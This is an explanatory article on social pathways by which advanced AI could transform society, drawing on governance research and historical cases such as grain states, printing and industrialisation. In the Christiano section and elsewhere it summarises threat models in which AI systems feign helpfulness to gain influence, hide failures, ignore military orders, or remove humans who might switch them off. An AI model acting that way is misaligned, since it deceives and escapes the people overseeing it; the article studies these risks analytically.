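# Cultural and social change as a route by which advanced AI transforms society

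## What does it mean for AI to transform society?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change societies by physical force, for instance through an engineered disease or a war that kills much of the population. It could also change who holds power, how courts and governments make decisions, who does the work and what people believe, without killing anyone. This second kind of change might leave people freer and richer, or leave most of them with little say over their own lives. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, have written about both kinds.

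AI has many definitions. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from the University of Oxford, defines it as machines capable of sophisticated information processing. It defines "advanced AI" as systems substantially more capable than those of 2018, whether or not they have the general abilities of a human mind. Advanced AI in this sense already exists.

As of December 2026, the leading AI systems are language models that also work as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts it among hundreds of long-standing problems AI has solved since September. More than 1,000 agents built a working prototype operating system in eight days,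 according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. Models do worse where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when the testing nonprofit METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmarks suggest.

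Whether AI transforms society depends on its effects, not on the difficulty of the problems it can solve. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would be very difficult but would change little about how most people live. Researchers use a separate term, "transformative AI", for AI defined by its effects on society.

### Transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a funder that was preparing in 2016 to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined it as AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Those revolutions were the shifts from hunting and gathering to settled farming, and from handwork to mechanised industry.

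Other common terms describe abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical machine that could do any intellectual task a human can, and a superintelligence would greatly exceed humans in virtually every domain. Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* points out that "transformative AI" refers instead to large effects on humanity, by any route. A system could qualify while lacking most human abilities if it were very good at a few that matter. Karnofsky's examples include a leap in surveillance, once machines can interpret masses of data that used to need human readers.

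Since a comparison with past revolutions leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed test. An AI passes if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
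- It is itself a technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes the main driver of the transition.

The science and jobs items in the detailed test are again about ability, so the test is not purely one of effects. Karnofsky grants that neither definition strictly implies the other. The difference matters because a machine that could do most jobs would not transform society until employers bought it, the law permitted it and other people tolerated it.

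Two years later, Dafoe's agenda set a lower bar, covering advanced AI that could lead to "radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". A footnote ranks impacts by size, from the mundane reorganisation of industries up to "revolutionary impacts" on Karnofsky's scale, and places Dafoe's own usage in between. Dafoe argued for the lower bar because very large changes can start small. The first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. Dafoe also acknowledged that a broader concept can draw attention away from the biggest impacts. Including power matters too, because it covers political changes that may not show up in national income. Dafoe expected that AI could give authoritarian governments new tools of repression, and that it could also make democratic decision-making more effective and accountable.

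Readers often picture a far smaller change than Karnofsky meant by "transformative AI". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributes this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the difference, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The transition that followed the industrial revolution changed these measures much more than any other event, including the Black Death and the two world wars. The comparison needs some care because measures of this kind track long-run change, so a disaster can kill a huge number of people and still have little effect on them if the survivors rebuild.

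People disagree about whether AI will meet any of these definitions. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into "transformationalists", who think AGI is on the horizon and will alter society as we know it, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will do this. They treat this dispute as prior to the more visible one over whether AI will help or harm humanity. In their account, the dispute over transformation rests less on technical facts than on beliefs about history, such as how far ahead anyone can predict technology and whether progress keeps accelerating.

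### Three levels of change

"Comparable to the industrial revolution" is still vague. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) found every existing definition ambiguous and turned to the history of technology for a more precise one. Economic historians often write about general purpose technologies, which begin with much room for improvement and come to be widely used, with many applications and effects far beyond their own industry. Electricity is the standard example. Nuclear weapons do not fit this description, but they transformed warfare and international relations. Farming changed civilisation more deeply than either electricity or nuclear weapons.

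Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that these cases all involve **practically irreversible change**. Borrowing from Aviel Verbruggen, they call a change irreversible if its effects are long-lasting, if revoking it is impossible or extremely costly, and if it creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent. They add "practically" because nobody can be sure that a change is irreversible in theory. A change qualifies if no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available.

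Changes brought by a technology can become hard to reverse when society depends on it. Getting rid of electricity today would very likely kill a catastrophic number of people, because healthcare and international trade would break down. A technology can also permanently change incentives, as nuclear weapons did for great powers.

A related idea is **lock-in**, a state of affairs that has become extremely hard or impossible to reverse. The QWERTY keyboard layout dates from an 1878 typewriter patent, and many people now consider it suboptimal, but so much depends on it that a switch is very unlikely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the term neutrally, so a society could lock in a good arrangement as well as a bad one.

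A change must at least be irreversible to count as transformative. Transformative changes differ in *breadth* (how many aspects of life they affect) and *extremity* (how large they are relative to their time). Combining the two gives three levels of transformation.

| Level | Potential effect | Historical analogue | Possible AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Practically irreversible change, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | The effect of nuclear weapons on warfare | AI-driven surveillance, drone swarms |
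| Transformative AI | Practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life; a pervasive rise in productivity is a key sign | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Computers that people operate in ordinary language, automated decision-making across industries |
| Radically transformative AI | The same breadth, plus radical change in measures of human progress and well-being, or the reversal of trends that once looked irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks, or that automate much of science |

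Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs in the bottom row, even though another row has that name. Without a qualifier, the term is best kept for AI that meets Karnofsky's threshold of bringing about a change in society comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger.

Change at one level need not lead to change at the next. Nuclear weapons transformed war but did not, at least directly, lead to anything broader. Radical change could also arrive without smaller changes beforehand to serve as a warning. The top level includes improvements as well as disasters, such as the reversal of trends that people had given up on changing. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give the example of the inequality left by colonialism, which radically transformative AI might erase or strengthen.

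The irreversibility test excludes some problems that people care about. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems because, they argue, a century of progress shows that such problems are reversible to a significant degree. That is defensible if the aim is to sort changes by permanence, but permanence is a poor measure of how much harm a problem does before it is reversed.

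It is also hard to know which level a given change belongs to. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place mass surveillance at the narrow level, since its main effects would be on policing, privacy and the power of the state, but they concede that it could reach much further if it resulted in robust authoritarianism. Karnofsky had already listed surveillance among the technologies that might drive a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. The same surveillance technology could fall at either level, depending on what governments did with it and whether anyone could stop them.

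The measures used to identify transformation can also miss social and political change. To show how exceptional the industrial revolution was, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot world economic output and war-making capacity over four thousand years. Neither measure would change if control of a society passed to a handful of people while its wealth and military strength stayed the same. They recognize at least part of this problem, and warn that the effects on politics, power and daily life are at least as important to prepare for as any gain in productivity.

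They also find no clear evidence that any single technology has radically transformed society on its own. Domesticated plants and steam power may have started the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but the full changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, possibly interacting with other social factors. AI may be unusual because it is a method that yields a whole cluster of technologies, such as language processing, computer vision and robotics. That would supply the technological part of a transformation, but describing the social part requires some separate terms.

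### What there is to change

An **institution** is a lasting set of rules and roles that organises behaviour, such as a court, a market, a ministry or a family. A school, for example, has a timetable, teachers, pupils and a head, and it carries on after all of those people have been replaced.

A **power structure** is the pattern of who can enforce decisions and who can block them. A school's head can expel a pupil, the education ministry can close the school, and parents can vote against the government that runs the ministry. The **division of labour** is who, or what, does which tasks. In a school, teachers mark the essays and a machine rings the bell. **Culture** is the beliefs, values, practices and works that people learn from one another. A school's culture includes the belief that copying is cheating, and playground games that aren't in any curriculum.

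A **pathway** is a chain of causes leading from an AI capability to a large change in society. Suppose a program can mark essays as well as a teacher can. Schools buy it to save money, which changes the division of labour. The education ministry then ranks schools by the program's marks, and some power moves from teachers to whoever sets the marking standard. After some years, pupils write, and perhaps come to admire, the kind of essay that scores well. They may also get faster and fairer marking, and their teachers may have more time to teach. This is a social pathway because its main links are changes in power, institutions, the division of labour or culture. Essay marking alone would not amount to a revolution, which would require similar chains to run through most of social life at once.

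Dafoe's later handbook chapter *AI Governance*, which shares its main title with the research agenda, gives a reason to expect some spread of this kind. General purpose technologies disrupt existing processes and the social and political relations that depend on them, so some groups, companies and countries rise while others fall.

How much control people would keep over such changes depends partly on **misalignment**, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. Dafoe compares it to the old, unsolved political problem of keeping corporations, armies and parties under control. Control also depends on the speed of AI progress. The extreme case is an **intelligence explosion**, in which AI does the research that improves AI and progress becomes very rapid. A milder version has begun. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*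 reports that METR found benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of AI, though human researchers still direct the work.

Misaligned or very fast-moving AI could lead to a physical catastrophe. It could also lead to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step without AI seizing power in a coordinated way. AI that does what its users want could still completely reorganise a society, for better or worse. Karnofsky's definition allows for all of these. It leaves open whether changes in power, institutions, the division of labour and culture could, by themselves, make AI's impact as large as that of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, or whether the impact would be closer to that of electricity.

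## How does a social pathway differ from a physical catastrophe?

A physical catastrophe is mass death or destruction by biological or physical means. Social pathways, like the one that began with automated essay marking, need neither. The two differ in how change comes about. Discussions of AI often mix this difference with how fast the change happens, whether anyone wants it, and what the world is like afterwards. This makes it easy to picture catastrophes as sudden and deliberate, and social change as slow, accidental and mild.

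### Mechanism, speed, intent and outcome

The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others, as some hypothetical scenarios show.

| Scenario | Mechanism | Speed | Intent | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to design and release a deadly virus | Physical | Sudden | Someone wants it | Collapse or extinction |
| AI makes nuclear missiles easier to find, and a frightened government fires first | Physical | Sudden | Nobody wants the war | Mass death |
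| Automated industry uses up the farmland and water that people need | Physical | Gradual | Nobody wants it | Extinction |
| A general uses AI to take over the government overnight | Social | Sudden | Someone wants it | Rule by a small group |
| Employers and ministries hand more and more decisions to AI | Social | Gradual | Nobody wants the result | Disempowerment |
| Reformers use AI to make courts quicker and fairer | Social | Gradual | Someone wants it | A changed but good society |

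Intent also comes in degrees. In a comment on Clarke and Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a reader borrows a scale from law that runs from harm someone wants, through known side effects, recklessness and negligence, to accidents nobody could have expected. For example, a company that replaces its staff with AI may know that they will lose bargaining power, even if it doesn't want that.

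Existential catastrophes destroy humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The precipice* (2020), divides them by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a dystopia in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. None of these categories depends on the cause. Bostrom's earlier scheme, in *Existential Risks* (2002), classified catastrophes by both outcome and speed. One of its classes is the "bang", which the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* describes as the relatively sudden end of intelligent life on Earth, so a slow extinction would not be a bang.

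Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, put permanent disempowerment alongside extinction and collapse. They define it as a permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to restore it. People could be alive and prosperous throughout. In their account, a catastrophe starts with a hazard that spreads because nobody manages to stop it, and ends when attempts at recovery fail. Disempowerment can happen without a disaster, as AI takes over important decisions, people's ability to act for themselves erodes, and the means of restoring that ability disappear.

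Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each link needs its own evidence. Proof that companies let AI make decisions, for example, would not show that people were unable to take those decisions back. All three of their endpoints are bad, so none can describe a society that AI changes for the better.

### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019, researchers usually divided AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, such as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, such as making fake videos to disrupt politics. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories focus attention on the last step before the harm. They added a structural perspective, which looks at how technology changes people's surroundings and incentives, and how existing incentives shape the use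 of technology.

One historical example is the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railways contributed to its outbreak because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise either quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still debate how much this mattered. If the interpretation is right, the railways helped to cause the war while working as intended.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish accident, misuse and structural risks by imagining that one person had behaved differently. A more careful engineer might have prevented an accident, and a less malicious user might not have misused the system. A structural risk would stay about the same whoever behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

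A structural cause can still lead to a physical catastrophe, so "structural" and "social" do not mean the same thing. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find another's missiles and submarines, even a government that wanted only to defend itself might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis. AI would then have raised the risk of nuclear war even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Conversely, misuse can cause purely social change, as when a government uses AI surveillance to silence its critics.

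The categories also overlap. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone even though it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Clarke and Whittlestone see both incompetence and bad incentives in this case. They treat structure as a way of looking at any risk, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

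*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a newer version of the scheme that sorts risks partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent. In misalignment, the AI system does, and knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. In a mistake, the AI system does not know that it is causing harm. In a structural risk, many people, organisations or AI systems interact badly without any one of them being at fault. The paper sorts risks this way to match them with safeguards, and it leaves structural risks out of its plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. This is reasonable in an engineering plan, but it excludes many of the social pathways.

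### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, sorts existential risks by how the harm builds up. A **decisive** risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The standard example is a superintelligence that, to make paperclips, gathers resources and removes any humans who might switch it off. An **accumulative** risk comes from many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

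A decisive catastrophe begins with one system that reaches almost every part of society, while an accumulative catastrophe begins with many systems that each disrupt a few areas, such as markets or elections. These disruptions then make one another worse. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", named after the problems in it: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

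The scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and connected devices run much of daily life. Personalised propaganda and fake videos have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use hijacked household devices to attack power and communication networks, and private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, while the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The collapse then goes as follows:

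1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents and leaves billions of people in the dark.
2. Financial markets, which AI had already destabilised, crash.
3. Protests and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order.
4. AI systems in healthcare and communications start to fail under the strain.
5. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.
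6. So many essential systems have failed together that civilisation may never recover.

Most of the problems that build up before the attack are social, but the trigger is an attack on physical infrastructure and the chain ends in war. The social damage matters because it removes society's ability to recover. With more trust and better-functioning governments, the blackouts might have been a terrible but temporary disaster. An accumulative risk therefore differs from a social pathway. An accumulative risk also ends in collapse by definition, which excludes a society that stays orderly and rich while its people lose control.

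Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread, but weaker evidence that recovery would fail, since most economies recovered. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes the related criticism that the scenario includes feedback that worsens the problems but none that limits them, such as effective political opposition.

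The distinction could still be useful for policy. For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends centralised controls modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risks, she prefers a network of bodies that watch different sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators do.

### Five areas of long-term impact

Classifications based on accidents, misuse and existential catastrophes leave out benefits, because all three are harms. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) group impacts by the part of life that AI changes, and look for benefits and harms in each. They count an impact as long-term if it would affect many future generations.

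| Area | Possible benefits | Possible harms |
|---|---|---|
| Science | An end to disease; energy technology that limits climate change | Engineered pathogens and other new weapons |
| Cooperation and conflict | Better communication between countries; more credible agreements | Automated military systems that escalate by mistake; weaker nuclear deterrence |
| Power and inequality | Economic growth that reduces poverty | A small group that uses AI to gain power and keep it |
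| Epistemics (how people form beliefs and solve problems) | Earlier warning of epidemics; help with difficult questions in ethics and politics | Mass persuasion; communities that no longer talk to one another |
| Values | Faster moral progress; less pressure to put competition before other values | AI with different goals steers the future; competition wears away what people care about |

Some of the benefits of advanced AI would also come through social pathways. For example, two countries might both want to limit dangerous biological research, but neither trusts the other to keep its word. AI that monitored the riskiest laboratories could let each side check the other's claims. The countries could then sign an agreement that had been too risky before, and regular checks might grow into a lasting institution.

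Clarke and Whittlestone think that AI could have long-term impacts through any one of these areas without reaching AGI first. The areas do not correspond neatly to mechanisms. Science includes both a deadly virus and the end of disease, which would be an enormous biological change but not a catastrophe. Conflict could kill millions or end in a peaceful shift of power. Most of the social pathways are in power, epistemics and values.

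In their survey, Clarke and Whittlestone found more support for some harms than for the matching benefits. They had particular trouble finding work on how AI could reduce inequality in a lasting way. They also saw more investment in abilities that could worsen conflict than in ones that could improve cooperation. They were judging research and investment in 2022, and a benefit that few people have studied is not necessarily unlikely.

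### Christiano's two failures

An AI catastrophe can begin as a social change and end in violence. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how this might happen if developers fail to build AI that tries to do what people intend. Its two parts differ in what the AI systems pursue.

In Part I, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure. Police can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and a company can measure its profits more easily than the good it does for its customers. For a while people notice and correct measures that go wrong, but as society becomes more complicated, they need AI to make the corrections too. Police systems might eventually keep reported crime down by hiding failures and suppressing complaints.

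In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", some countries may try to slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. People do get richer for a time, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Eventually humans lose any real ability to influence where society is going.

In Part II the systems pursue influence for themselves. Training could produce such systems by accident, because performing well is a sensible strategy for any system seeking more influence. They would look helpful and do useful work until society depended on them too heavily to survive many failures at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack would then set off a cascade in which more and more of them stopped behaving as intended. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang" and expects it to cause a lot of destruction. Humans could also lose control quietly, for example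 if military leaders gave an order and the automated forces ignored it.

In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman objected that the essay led readers to imagine a future without robot armies. He argued that these stories end with AI controlling the means of force, and that readers should know this. Christiano accepted that Part I was misleading in one sense, since a robot takeover might follow within roughly a year. But he placed the real failure earlier, at the last point where people could have changed course, because it would be far too late by the time robots were killing people.

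Shulman and Christiano also disagreed about how stable the world of Part I would be. Shulman expected people with fairly well-aligned AI to use it to repair the damage, and people who could no longer do so to lose nearly everything. Christiano thought developers might solve enough of the problem to prevent killing for a while without solving all of it. That period could seem long because so much would happen in it, even if it lasted only a short time. On either view, a society that had peacefully lost control would probably not stay that way for long.

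### Four hard cases

Suppose a president uses AI to seize power without a shot being fired. AI systems run the surveillance network and the armed drones, so the president no longer needs officers who might refuse an illegal order. The takeover works through obedience, since the whole state now follows one person's orders. The change is social, sudden and intended, but it still involves the threat of force, because people submit partly out of fear of the drones.

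A physical catastrophe can trigger a lasting social change. Suppose terrorists release an engineered virus that kills millions of people, and the government takes emergency powers, enforces them with AI surveillance and never gives them up. People accepted emergency rule because of the deaths, but it continues ten years after the last infection more because of the surveillance and because courts and parliaments can no longer end it.

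AI could also lead a population to hand over control by changing what people believe. Voters might come to trust an AI adviser more than their parliament and approve a constitution that gives the AI the final say. This could happen because the AI or its developer sought power, or simply because the advice was very good.

Whether this counts as a loss depends on how the voters came to their view and whether they can change it. Christiano contrasts persuading people with helping them work out what is true. Sienicki and Sienicki do not count delegation alone as disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. A constitution that voters could repeal next year would be a very large institutional change, and perhaps a good one. The change would be much more worrying if the adviser controlled the news and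 could block repeal.

A society might grow rich while its people lose all say in how it is run. Everyone would have a comfortable home, excellent medical care and plenty of free time, but AI would make every important decision. The cause would be a steady transfer of decisions from people to AI, which may involve no dramatic event.

It is surprisingly hard to say what these people have lost. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. They add that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, if AI disrupts the systems that people rely on. They also summarise three forms of disempowerment from the work of Adam Bales:

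- **Domination**: AI actively exercises power over people.
- **Incapacitation**: AI undermines people's power to get what they want.
- **Disenfranchisement**: AI plays the key role in deciding humanity's future.

The people in the rich society are disenfranchised but can still get most of what they want in daily life. Some readers would call this a good society, and others would call it a comfortable prison. It would be one of Ord's dystopias only if life there had little or no value. A society could be both "disempowered" and "good", because the first term describes who makes the decisions and the second is a judgement about the society as a whole.

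### Would it still happen if nobody died?

One way to tell a social pathway from a physical catastrophe is to ask whether the large change would still happen if the scenario had no deaths or destruction but was otherwise the same. If it would, the pathway is social.

A change counts as social if it could happen without mass death or physical destruction. A coup, the persuasion of voters and a society becoming rich all meet this test. A nuclear war does not, because the deaths and destruction are the change. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the unequal and heavily watched society meets the test, but its later collapse does not. The pandemic case meets it only if the government could have taken and kept the same powers because of a threat alone.

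The test works badly when force matters but nobody uses it. The president's coup passes because nobody dies, yet it might have failed if people had known that the drones could not fire. In such cases it also helps to ask whether the change would still happen if the weapons did not work.

A peaceful loss of control passes the test, but if Shulman is right that AI would soon control the means of force, most of the suffering may come later and be physical. The test therefore has to apply to one change at a time. It also doesn't clearly show which cause matters more when a disaster needs both. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, society might have survived either the blackouts or the distrust alone.

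The test also separates social pathways only from catastrophes, not from beneficial physical changes. A cure for ageing would pass as a social pathway because it involves no deaths, even though the main link in its causal chain is biological.

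## How did earlier technologies change power, institutions and work?

Transformative AI is usually measured against the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which changed who held power as well as how people produced things. Thousands of years after people began to sow grain, their descendants were paying taxes to kings, and about a century after mill owners installed machines, many factory workers could vote. Printing is a useful third case because it may have helped to split the Western Church, even though economists have found no effect on national output.

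It is hard to show that a technology caused a social change, because places that adopt it early are often unusual in other ways. Economists therefore look for an **instrument**, something that makes adoption more likely but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose a city got a technology early only because it was near the inventor's workshop. If the city later developed differently from similar cities further away, the technology is a likely reason. The method works only if the instrument has no other effect on the outcome, which researchers can test but never fully prove.

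### Farming and the first states

People in south-west Asia began to grow crops around 11,000 years ago, and the first states appeared there roughly 5,000 years later. The traditional explanation, which goes back to Adam Smith and earlier writers, is that farmers produced more food than they needed to survive, and this surplus fed people who did not farm, such as soldiers, officials and eventually kings. If this is right, states should have formed where the land was most productive.

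*The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that the rise of states depended on how easily a ruler could take the crop. Wheat and barley have a short harvest season, so a family has to store enough to last the year. Stored grain keeps well and provides a lot of energy for its weight, so a tax collector can seize part of it and carry it to a distant court. Farmers can dig up cassava, a tropical root, at any time of year, but it rots soon after harvest, and roots and tubers are about 70% water. A village could therefore grow plenty of cassava and still have little worth confiscating.

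The political scientist James C. Scott had pointed to the same pattern in *Against the Grain* (2017), observing that "virtually all classical states were based on grain" and that there is no record of cassava, yam or taro states. In Scott's account, grain suited officials because it ripened above ground at a predictable time, so they could see the crop, measure it and arrive when it was ready. Mayshar and colleagues question the idea that a surplus had to come first, which Scott did not.

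To illustrate their reasoning with invented numbers, suppose 100 farmers grow exactly enough food for 100 people, and a ruler starts to take some of it. Hunger reduces the population to 80. Each remaining farmer now has more land and grows more food, so together they produce enough for 90, and the ruler can take food for ten people every year without shrinking the population further. Taxation has created the surplus, rather than the surplus making taxation possible. They also doubt that better farming would have left a surplus by itself, because when hunter-gatherers improved their techniques, the extra food supported more people.

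Mayshar and colleagues' first test uses the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database of pre-industrial societies. For 1,248 of these societies, they compared the main crop with the number of levels of political authority above the local community, from none to a large state. Because rulers might have made people grow grain, the researchers needed an instrument for the choice of crop. They used soil and climate data to calculate how many more calories a hectare could yield under cereals than under roots and tubers.

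Growing cereals led to more complex hierarchies. Societies that relied on roots and tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies that didn't farm, and productive land did not by itself increase hierarchy.

Most of these records are only a century or two old, so Mayshar and colleagues also looked at change over time. After 1492, ships carried crops such as maize and potatoes between the Americas and the rest of the world. The new crops changed how much food each region could grow and how far cereals outperformed roots. Across the territories of 159 modern countries, a growing advantage for cereals led to more hierarchy, but more productive land did not. More than 4,000 archaeological sites show a similar pattern. The arrival of farming left more traces of hierarchy only in areas where it had probably begun with cereals.

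This is good evidence that rich land was not enough to produce a state, but it is not conclusive. Land productivity and the advantage of cereals are highly correlated (just under 0.8), so their effects are hard to separate. The tests also do not show why grain led to hierarchy. Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that villages may have needed leaders to run shared granaries, or that grain may have encouraged trade, which requires law and order.

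Rulers and officials benefited most clearly. Whether farmers lost depends on what one compares them with. In Mayshar and colleagues' mathematical model, even a selfish ruler leaves farmers better off than they would be among bandits, because the ruler drives the bandits away and commits to a tax rate. But farmers in the model grow grain only where its advantage over tubers is large enough to make up for the tax. Elsewhere they grow tubers, which nobody can take from them.

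### Printing, city growth and the Reformation

Johannes Gutenberg set up the first European press with movable metal type in Mainz, Germany, around 1450. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that by 1500 printers had opened shops in 205 cities and book prices had fallen by two-thirds. Dittmar asked whether getting a press made cities grow faster.

Printing could help a city grow by spreading business skills. Merchants had to convert currencies, calculate interest and divide profits, and printers sold hundreds of textbooks and manuals that explained how. The first known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young people who planned to go into trade. The benefits stayed local because books were heavy and easily damaged by damp. Sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30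 days.

Overall, Dittmar finds that cities with printing presses before 1500 grew 60% faster over the next century than otherwise similar cities, though individual estimates vary a lot. In the main regression, which controls for size, ports, rivers, universities and political institutions, having a press made a city about a fifth larger by 1600.

Printers may have chosen cities that were about to boom anyway. Dittmar found that the print cities had no clear advantage in the century before 1500, then used distance from Mainz as an instrument for getting a press early. Casting type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which early printers kept secret. Most of them had trained under Gutenberg and his partners, or under their former apprentices, and nobody published full instructions until 1540. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early. Before printing,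 these cities had not been larger, faster-growing or more likely to have a university.

With this instrument, the estimated effect rises to 78% extra growth between 1500 and 1600. Dittmar repeated the calculation with distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and none produced a significant result.

The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. The margin of error around the 78% estimate runs from almost no effect to a tripling of the city's population. Most of the benefit went to ports, and inland print cities had only a small advantage that could be due to chance. This pattern fits the theory about merchants, and the evidence is stronger because ports were less likely than other cities to get a press.

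Printing may also have changed what people believed. In 1517 Martin Luther published a list of complaints about the Catholic Church, and the protest grew into the Reformation, in which much of northern Europe left the Church. By 1520, Luther's writings had sold more than 300,000 copies. Reformers relied on cheap pamphlets of about eight pages, which were easy to hide and which one literate person could read aloud to a crowd. Printers usually reprinted a popular pamphlet locally instead of importing it, so a city with its own press had much better access to the new ideas.

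Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, tested whether these cities were more likely to convert. A simple comparison, which suggests they were not, is misleading because printers went to large cities and to cities with bishops, where the Church bought a great deal of printed material and its influence made conversion less likely. Rubin therefore controlled for size, bishops, universities, political independence, and distance from Wittenberg and Zürich, where the main reformers worked, and again used distance from Mainz as the instrument. The 2012 version of the study gives estimates for three dates.

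| Year | Extra chance of being Protestant, with controls only | Extra chance, using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | No clear effect | 52 percentage points |
| 1560 | 9 percentage points | 44 percentage points |
| 1600 | 11 percentage points | 29 percentage points |

The published version puts the effect in 1600 at 29 percentage points or more. Rubin thinks presses mattered most at the start of the Reformation, and that politics and the Catholic response mattered more later.

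The gap between the two columns is large, so the result depends heavily on whether distance from Mainz is a good instrument. Rubin also found no link between distance from Mainz and city growth in the 1500s, at least in regions where only some cities converted. This is a problem for Dittmar's largest estimate, which needs such a link. The German findings may also not fully apply elsewhere. Pettegree and Hall warn in *Reformation and the Book* that ideas about print and the Reformation are based mostly on Germany in the movement's first decades.

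Merchants, printers and reformers gained from these changes. In cities that became Protestant, the clergy lost their privileges, and the authorities usually confiscated or destroyed the Church's wealth. Many print cities in Germany and the Netherlands also grew slowly during the wars between Catholics and Protestants. Dittmar notes that printing had helped spread the religious divisions behind those wars.

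### Factory work and the Engels' pause

In Britain between the mid-1700s and the mid-1800s, tasks that artisans had done at home or in small workshops moved into mechanized factories, where people worked fixed hours under supervision. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) describes how this created jobs for machine operators, mechanics and managers, while migration to the cities changed family life.

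For decades, workers got little of the extra wealth. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Allen compares output per worker with the real wage, which measures what workers could buy with their pay.

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

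Allen estimates that the labour share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 1700s to about half in the mid-1800s, then recovered by 1900. The share going to owners of capital more than doubled, from 20% to over 40%.

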